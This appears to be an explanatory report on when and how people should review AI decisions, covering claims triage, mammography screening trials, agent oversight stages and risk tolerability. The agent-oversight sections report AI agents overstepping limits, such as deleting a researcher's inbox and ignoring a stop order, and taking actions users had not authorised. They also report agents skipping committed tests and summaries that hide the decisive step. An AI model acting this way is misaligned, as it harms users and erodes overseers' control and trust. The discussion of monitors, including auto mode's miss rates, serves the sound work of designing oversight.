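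A more recent field, learning to defer, also takes the person's abilities into account. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a system to make predictions and, at the same time, to decide when to hand a case to a person. A claim that confuses the system should go to a person only if people do better than the system on similar claims. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the expert's fee, which is close to the break-even rule.

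However, handing over the whole case can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a system that has a patient's vital signs and a doctor who learns the patient's history in conversation. If the system defers, the doctor decides from the history alone, but if the doctor enters the history into the system, its prediction can draw on both. Similarly, an employee in a claims office could phone the claimant about a missing date and run the claim again, without having to second-guess a decision already on the screen.

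### Selecting by uncertainty, by stakes and at random

Selecting by uncertainty means checking the cases with the highest estimated chance of error. This makes good use of reviewers' time. At the claims office, one in 10 doubtful claims contains an error, compared with one in 50 claims overall, although reviewers miss half the errors in the claims they check. But this method can't find errors in decisions with a high confidence score. Ten of the office's 20 daily errors are among the 900 claims that nobody checks.

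Those errors may also have a common cause. If the insurer changes its rules on water damage and nobody updates the system, the system will keep applying the old rules with the same high scores, so none of the affected claims will look doubtful. Such errors are especially worrying because they can continue for months.

Selecting by stakes means checking the cases where an error would do the most harm. If a false override still costs $400, a claim with a 1% chance of error and $4,000 at stake is worth checking, because the check should prevent $20 of losses and cost about $6. A claim with a 10% chance of error but only $20 at stake is not worth checking. An office that checks only large claims will miss small errors, which may add up if there are many.

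An organisation that judges the stakes of a case from the system's own output can miss dangerous errors. At the repairs desk, the dangerous error is a hazard rated as routine, and a coordinator who checks only the reports rated urgent will never see one. The association should judge the stakes from something the system didn't produce, such as whether the tenant ticked the box for gas. The insurer should use the amount the claimant asked for instead of the amount the system proposes to pay.

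Random selection misses most errors because it leaves most cases unchecked, but it is useful for learning about the cases that the other methods leave out. Suppose the claims office randomly checks 50 of the 900 unselected claims each day. At an error rate of 1.1%, these checks cost about $187 a day more than they save. The $1,440 the office gains on the doubtful claims covers that loss.

In two working weeks, the reviewers would read 500 of these claims and notice about three errors. If the change to the water damage rules pushed the error rate to 4%, they would notice about ten, enough to make the office investigate. Random checks are also hard to evade because claimants can't predict which claims will be drawn, whereas they may learn that nobody looks at claims under $500.

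A workable arrangement therefore combines these methods, sending a reviewer any claim where an error would be severe and the reviewer could catch it, any other claim that passes the break-even test, and a random sample of the rest. The office should keep the results of the random sample separate, because the other reviewed claims are unusual by design and their error rate would be a poor guide to the system as a whole.

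### The limit set by staff

So far, the decision to send a claim to a reviewer has depended only on that claim. But claims share the same reviewers, so sending one for a check can delay others. One reviewer can do 105 four-minute checks in a seven-hour day. The 100 doubtful claims would keep that person busy 95% of the time, leaving only 20 minutes spare.

It would mean long waits. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, claims arrive at random and the time per check varies around an average. If *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a check begins is:

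*u*/(1 − *u*) × the average time per check

When checks average four minutes, claims wait an average of 16 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 76 minutes at 95%. The wait grows because a reviewer with little free time can't catch up after several claims arrive together. The model is only a rough guide. The waits would be half as long if every check took exactly four minutes, and shorter if each day started with an empty queue.

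Each extra claim sent to the reviewer also delays the claims behind it. In the same model, one more claim adds about 96 minutes of waiting across all claims when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and about 1,600 minutes at 95%. If a minute's delay costs one cent, this adds about $1 to the cost of a check at 80% and $16 at 95%. Checking a doubtful claim gains only $14.40 on average, so many of these checks would no longer be worth it at 95%.

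Saketos and colleagues use a rule that sends a case to an expert only if the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the review plus the future waiting it causes. As the backlog grows, the expected cost of an error must be higher for a case to be sent, and when the queue is full, none are. In their simulations, methods that took account of the queue generally did much better than methods that ignored it, unless the experts could clear each case before the next one arrived.

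This means a risky case gets less protection on a busy day. An insurer may accept that for a $400 claim, but a landlord can't let a report of a possible gas leak go unread because it arrived on a busy Monday. Where an error could injure someone, the organisation should decide in advance which cases always go to a person, put them at the front of the queue and employ enough people for the busiest hours.

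The random sample brings the claims office's total to 150 checks a day, more than one reviewer can do. If two reviewers shared one queue, each would be busy 71% of the time and the average wait would fall to about four minutes. The office would pay for some idle time, but it would get shorter waits and spare capacity for unusually busy mornings.

### One reader or two: the Swedish breast-screening trial

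The best evidence on selective review in real work comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

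The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas after reading the image without them. They made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests. When the software produced no score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

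Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (61,248 against 109,692). They still found more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, shows how well the score separated the examinations in the AI group:

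| AI score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reader had far more to find among the high scores than among the lower ones, where there were so few cancers that a second reader could have added little. The reasoning is the same as at the claims office, except that the trial was choosing between one person and two rather than between one and none.

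The AI's supplier had designed the score to put about a tenth of examinations in each of the ten levels. In the full trial, only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10. The difference reduced the radiologists' work, but an equal shift in the other direction would have given them much more to read than planned. An organisation that adopts a cut-off should therefore test it on its own cases before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

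There is also some evidence that the radiologists didn't simply follow the score. The software flagged the examinations with the highest scores, about 1% of them, and the radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were missed at screening, and others have grown since. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per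 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that criterion.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, and the researchers say the trial was too small to show an improvement in this measure (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). The fair reading is that the programme saved nearly half its reading work without a meaningful increase in interval cancers. That is still impressive, and many Swedish regions have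 started to adopt the method.

The extra cancers can't be credited to selection alone, because the AI group also differed from the standard group in the number of readers, the visible scores and the highlighted areas. The highlighting may have led radiologists to the additional cancers, while the selection saved the time. Lång and colleagues also expected the scores themselves to help, by making radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and covered a single round of screening. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

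### What the trial leaves open about reading without people

MASAI doesn't show that a screening programme can leave low-risk images to the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. In the earlier analysis, radiologists found 36 of the AI group's 244 cancers in examinations with scores of 1 to 9, including six in those with scores of 1 to 7. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the programme would have saved about 600 hours, at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, and missed at least those six cancers. Reading them took about 100 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer found, and some programmes might prefer to spend that time on patients with symptoms. Radiologists can also know things the AI doesn't. About a quarter of the women they called back after scores of 1 to 9 had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

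A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot did test reading some mammograms without a radiologist. It involved 31,301 women and the same AI system, according to Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the system classified as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. No radiologist saw the low-risk examinations, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

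The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr (2026). However, the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to pass the trial's test for being no worse. For each additional cancer found, roughly six more women without cancer were called back. The additional cancers must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists did read. To find out how many cancers the unread examinations contained, researchers would have to count the women diagnosed after a normal result, as MASAI did.

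## Choosing the stage of the work at which people check

Organizations have to decide when to check cases as well as which cases to check. The stage affects what the reviewer can see and can still prevent.

### What a reviewer can see and undo at each stage

Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent to tidy its list of 2,000 suppliers by merging duplicate entries, deleting firms that have closed, and emailing the rest to confirm their details.

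| Stage | What the reviewer can see | What they can still prevent or undo | Time to act | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Test results and the agent's permissions, but no real cases | Everything | As long as the launch can wait | Delays the launch once |
| At the plan | The steps the agent intends to take, and perhaps its assumptions | Everything | As long as the task can wait | One pause per task |
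| Before an action | One exact step, often without its purpose or effects | That step, but not always the earlier ones | As long as the agent can wait | One pause for every step checked |
| While it runs | Each step as it happens | Later steps, and earlier ones if they are reversible | Seconds or minutes | No pause, but it occupies the reviewer throughout |
| Afterwards | The finished list, the log and any complaints | Only what is reversible | Until the harm is done | No pause, but reading and rework take time |

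Before deployment, the reviewer has plenty of time but no real cases. For example, a test on a sample list may not include two separate firms with the same name and address. IMDA warns that organisations can't test every outcome of an agent's work in advance, so it recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them.

Limits on what an agent may do are useful at this stage because people can set them without predicting each case. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything beyond that. Another option is a sandbox, an environment where the agent can work without access to other systems. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic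 found that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut its coding agent's permission requests by 84%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people don't always use advance limits to decide what an AI may do. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, and the group with rules blocked 40%.

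The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent later asked for approval, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment, and the participants had nothing to lose. Even so, if a manager already knows that the agent should never change a supplier's bank details, "never" is a better rule than "ask".

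A plan shows the reviewer how the agent has understood the request. The wholesaler's agent might plan to count a supplier as closed if nobody has ordered from it for six months, which would delete every firm that sells Christmas decorations. The reviewer could prevent dozens of wrong deletions by correcting that line of the plan.

However, an agent may not do everything in an accepted plan. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers each reviewed two plans for changes to a piece of software. One came from a coding agent's normal plan mode, and the other from Waypoint, a tool that sets out the agent's assumptions and decisions and attaches pass-or-fail checks to each phase. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help. They kept 11 of the 18 commitments added by reviewers to the normal plans, and 31 of the 33 added to the Waypoint plans. Most of the broken commitments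 were for tests or final checks.

All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including one that left out planned changes to the web and mobile versions, so someone has to compare the finished work with the plan as well as test it. The structured plans also took an average of 18.0 minutes to review and revise, compared with 8.2 for the other plans. Because the two sets of commitments differed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the structure.

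Plan review and later review can weaken each other. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. Some of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for the finished work and so read less of the code. If one person skims the plan because a colleague will check the code, and the colleague skims the code because someone approved the plan, neither check will catch many problems.

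Before an action, the reviewer can see exactly what the agent is about to do but may not understand it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* finds that the most common kind of request, a single line of computer code, gives the reviewer the least information, while plans and previews of changes give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands, for example that a command will copy a database without changing the original.

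When a user refuses an agent's action, it can be unclear whether they are refusing only that action or the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend letting users specify which they mean. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a supplier's entry might try to empty it instead.

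Checking at this stage also reduces output the most. If the supplier job takes 3,000 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all would take someone more than eight hours, whereas reading the plan might take fifteen minutes.

Watching an agent live avoids those pauses, but the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely did it. They mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks, so they had little reason to watch. When they noticed a mistake, correcting the agent mid-task was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Live watching is easier to justify for short periods of sensitive work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with Operator, an agent that used websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences,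 required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

A reviewer who checks after the work is done has the finished result, which can be easier to judge than a list of commands. Checking only at the end was the dominant arrangement in the agents that *When Should Users Check?* (2025) covers. But users may not want this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during the task.

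Logs and summaries are weaker evidence than the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's recorded steps missed small errors with large effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that did the work may also write the explanation. For the supplier list, a reviewer should compare a sample of entries with the old list rather than rely on the agent's statement that it merged 140 duplicates. A reviewer who sends the work back may have to check all of it again, because the agent can change something else while fixing a mistake.

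### Using reversibility to choose the stage

**Irreversible harm needs a barrier before the action, while people can correct reversible errors later if they will notice them in time.**

The wholesaler can compare two stages by multiplying the share of errors a reviewer would catch at each stage by the share of the harm they could still prevent. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the command to merge two entries recognises 30% of wrong merges and prevents all the harm from those. Another reviewer reads the finished list the next morning and recognises 80%, but half the harm has already happened. The early check prevents 30% of the harm, while the later one prevents 40% and doesn't hold up the agent. If the agent emails the wrong supplier, a later check may prevent none of the harm, even if the reviewer catches every error.

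| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice an error? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two entries | Yes, from a backup | Yes, from the finished list | Afterwards |
| Deleting a closed firm | Yes, until the backup expires | Perhaps only at the next order | At the plan, then a sample before the backup expires |
| Emailing a supplier | No | Only after it has gone | Before sending |
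| Changing bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Not from the entry itself | Don't let the agent do it |

The second row shows why reversibility alone isn't enough. A wrong deletion is easy to reverse at first, but if the backup is kept for only 30 days and nobody orders from that supplier for three months, the error becomes permanent before anyone notices it.

Organisations can also make actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, recycle bins and dry runs, which show what an action would change without carrying it out. If the wholesaler's agent saves its emails as drafts, it can keep working through the list, and a person can approve all the emails in the morning before they are sent.

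These barriers may not interrupt work often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, often with a limited view of the surrounding system, and rare actions can cause most of the harm. Even so, it seems that many organisations could have a person approve every irreversible action without asking them to approve everything.

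The barrier has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. Removing the agent's permission to delete would have been a barrier. IMDA adds that the software should refuse an action by default when the approver is unreachable. It also recommends requiring approval for unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, because nobody can list every dangerous action in advance.

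### When immediate human control is less safe

The barrier before an action doesn't have to be a person, and for very fast or precise work a person can make things worse. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a textbook on medical regulation, gives the example of a machine learning robot for eye surgery. A surgeon who took over mid-movement might not know the device's exact state or be able to decide quickly enough. The chapter argues that taking the human out of the loop may be safer. The most effective supervision would then be continuous oversight combined with periodic review of past results, for individual patients or groups of patients.

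This seems to break the rule about irreversible harm, since an injury to the eye may be permanent. Reviewing last month's operations can't help a patient whom the robot has already injured, although it may reveal a pattern and protect later patients. People therefore have to control the risk before the operation starts, by testing the robot, limiting its movements and deciding whether the patient is suitable.

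RAPS doesn't compare the results of operations with and without immediate human control, so the example supports the reasoning but doesn't measure the benefit. A hospital shouldn't simply accept a manufacturer's claim that its device is too fast for human control, because the claim saves the manufacturer the cost of building a way to take over. The manufacturer should have to prove it, for instance with simulations in which surgeons try to intervene.

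A person who is there only as a fallback may offer little protection. RAPS gives the example of a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. The car might go 100,000 km without an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to take over in time. The owner of such a car can't move all the checking to another stage, because the design depends on the driver's attention.

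### How permission checks changed in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of moving human checks to other stages. The agent writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode, for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

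Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. People probably pay more attention to plans, but neither figure measures how often they catch problems, since most commands are harmless and a user might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate for plans also differs between systems. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, another coding system, where engineers approved 82% of plans.

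Many users had already stopped checking individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In Anthropic's data from earlier in the year, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so in effect many had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

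Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and make edits inside the project without an automated check. These edits are exempt because developers keep earlier versions of their code and can review or reverse the changes later. A second AI model checks riskier actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

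The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Blocking matters because passing a doubtful action to a person may not stop it. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

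To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

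Anthropic's figures also show how far the mistakes overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review every command in addition to auto mode would have added almost no safety. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. A person who saw far fewer requests might do better.

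The experiment measures detection directly, using known dangerous commands, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't give an employer a detection rate for its own staff. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful. Even if an employer's engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop about 54%, still well below auto mode's rate.

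The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose those points, and people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fading attention is still the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop.

Obviously dangerous actions are easier to catch than actions that only go further than the user wanted. In an earlier test, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to do something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but after a wrong block the agent can usually try again without taking up a person's time.

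In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. That request is fair, because Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison itself.

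Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm included deleting rows from a database in a live system that an organisation relies on. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

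These people were doing their own work, which makes up for one weakness of the experiment. But the percentages apply only to sessions that the safety systems had already flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it doesn't prove that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

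The evidence on output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, which could well explain some of the increase. But the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Employers should test whether they get a similar gain before they plan around it.

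Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article already have people check the agent's work where a mistake could be hard to undo. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

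For most other work, people now set limits in advance, judge plans and review the finished result. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright. One of them started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m., and had three pull requests to read in the morning. Checking at these stages still takes reviewers' time, and a team that produces 25% more pull requests has 25% more to review. An employer that stops asking for approvals during the work needs to set aside time for reading the results, or its engineers may approve finished code as quickly as they used to approve commands.

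## Finding out what workers and the public will accept

Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but people may still want a human to decide, even where a machine makes fewer errors. To learn what they will accept, an organisation has to find out separately whether the risk is low enough, whether it falls fairly on different people, and whether people want a human decision for its own sake. A tenant might think an automated repairs system is safe on average but object that it misses more hazards when tenants write in a second language, and also dislike having a computer judge how urgent her broken boiler is. Reducing total errors would not settle either objection.

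### How a safety regulator decides that a risk is low enough

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a well-developed method for judging risk. It was thinking of hazards such as explosions and toxic chemicals, but the reasoning also works for an AI system that can get someone killed. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions and gives rough boundaries for the risk of death:

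| One person's risk of death per year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit is stricter for the public when others impose the risk on them for society's benefit. Few activities come near either limit. In construction, for example, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. Most decisions therefore depend on what "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) means.

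The test comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas under the ALARP test an employer may have to pay more than the benefits are worth.

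There is no formula for how far the costs of reducing a risk can exceed the benefits. HSE reports rules of thumb from its own divisions, in which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. This calculation is usually unnecessary, because inspectors compare an employer's measures with established good practice. New technology often has no established practice, so the employer has to weigh the risk against the cost directly.

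### Costing one more reviewer

Suppose the housing association has 50,000 tenants and receives 75,000 repair reports a year. In every 1,000 reports, its system wrongly rates 10 hazards as routine, which adds up to 750 mistakes a year. If one in 10,000 of those mistakes killed a tenant, one tenant would die about every 13 years, and the average tenant's risk would be 1.5 in a million per year. That risk is in the tolerable region, so the association has to consider whether hiring another coordinator is reasonably practicable.

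The coordinator would cost £40,000 a year and, on the cautious estimate made earlier, would stop 15% of these errors, preventing one death in about 89 years. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so the benefit is about £15,000 a year and the cost is 2.7 times that. If the association applies the factor of two for low risks to the public, it can argue that the coordinator costs too much. But if the coordinator caught 30% of the errors, the cost would be only 1.3 times the benefit, and the association would have to hire them even though the post would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

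A ratio of 2.7 is also too close to the limit to decide the matter. According to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and exceeding the limit by less than this is not compelling evidence against a measure. The association also left injuries out of the benefits and compared today's wages with 2003 values. Correcting both would strengthen the case for hiring. But asking every tenant about gas on the report form costs very little, so the association should do that first and then work out what the coordinator would add.

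HSE counts only the employer's own costs, so the calculation leaves out the inconvenience to tenants who wait for approval. It does include any extra danger to them. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, any risk that a measure transfers to other people reduces its benefit. An approval queue that leaves a report of a gas leak unread for two hours would therefore count against using the coordinator.

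### What a limit on average risk leaves out

Suppose half of the missed hazards are in reports from the 10% of tenants who write in a second language. Their risk of death is 7.5 in a million per year, nine times that of the other tenants. Both groups' risks are far below the public limit of 1 in 10,000, but the tenants at greater risk could reasonably call the difference unfair.

HSE accepts that a low average risk can be unacceptable when it falls unfairly on vulnerable people. In the late 1990s, for example, the public's average risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, which is broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young.

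Unfair treatment and lost dignity fit the framework less well. HSE's money values cover death, injury and illness, but not the harm to an applicant whom a system rejects because of her sex, or who feels that nobody considered her as an individual. An employer could make up a price for these harms, but that would hide a judgement about rights inside a calculation. It would do better to use HSE's principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so that no saving could justify a discriminatory ranking. The employer would also need to ask applicants how much they mind being judged by a machine.

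### How much people would give up for a human decision

Researchers often use conjoint experiments to study what workers and the public will accept. Participants repeatedly choose between two invented options whose features vary at random, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature affects the choice.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems eight times each. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the chance that someone would choose it.

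| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
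| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued a human decision about as much as avoiding two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. If they wanted an appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more in a system that made more errors, but its value to them hardly changed. They didn't value human involvement more in error-prone systems either. This suggests that people value both partly for their own sake, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may instead doubt an appeal would work in a system that often errs. The experiment also presented every feature without drawbacks, and applicants might care less about a human decision if they had to wait three weeks for it.

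In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between human involvement and faster results. Results currently take about two weeks. Participants would need them 10 days sooner to accept AI in place of one of the usual two radiologists, 21 days sooner to accept triage like that in the Spanish trial, with no radiologist reading the lowest-risk images, and nearly 40 days sooner to accept AI alone. The last two figures are longer than the current wait, so faster results alone could not make up for triage or AI alone.

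These averages combine sharply different views. About 40% of participants cared most about accuracy and had fairly weak preferences about how the programme used AI, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. A programme that adopted the arrangement with the best average score would displease a large minority, some of whom might stop coming. Pearce and colleagues estimate that ignoring these preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. Letting people request a human reading might work better than one arrangement for everybody.

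People can care more about how well an AI performs than about whether a human is present. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. Having a clinician present raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one that was as good raised it by 19.1 points, and one better than a specialist raised it by 32.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 health care studies of this kind in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications.

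*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with an eye disease cared about the error rate and about having the result checked, but had almost no preference between a human and an AI checker. An organisation shouldn't assume that people who ask for a second check want a human to do it.

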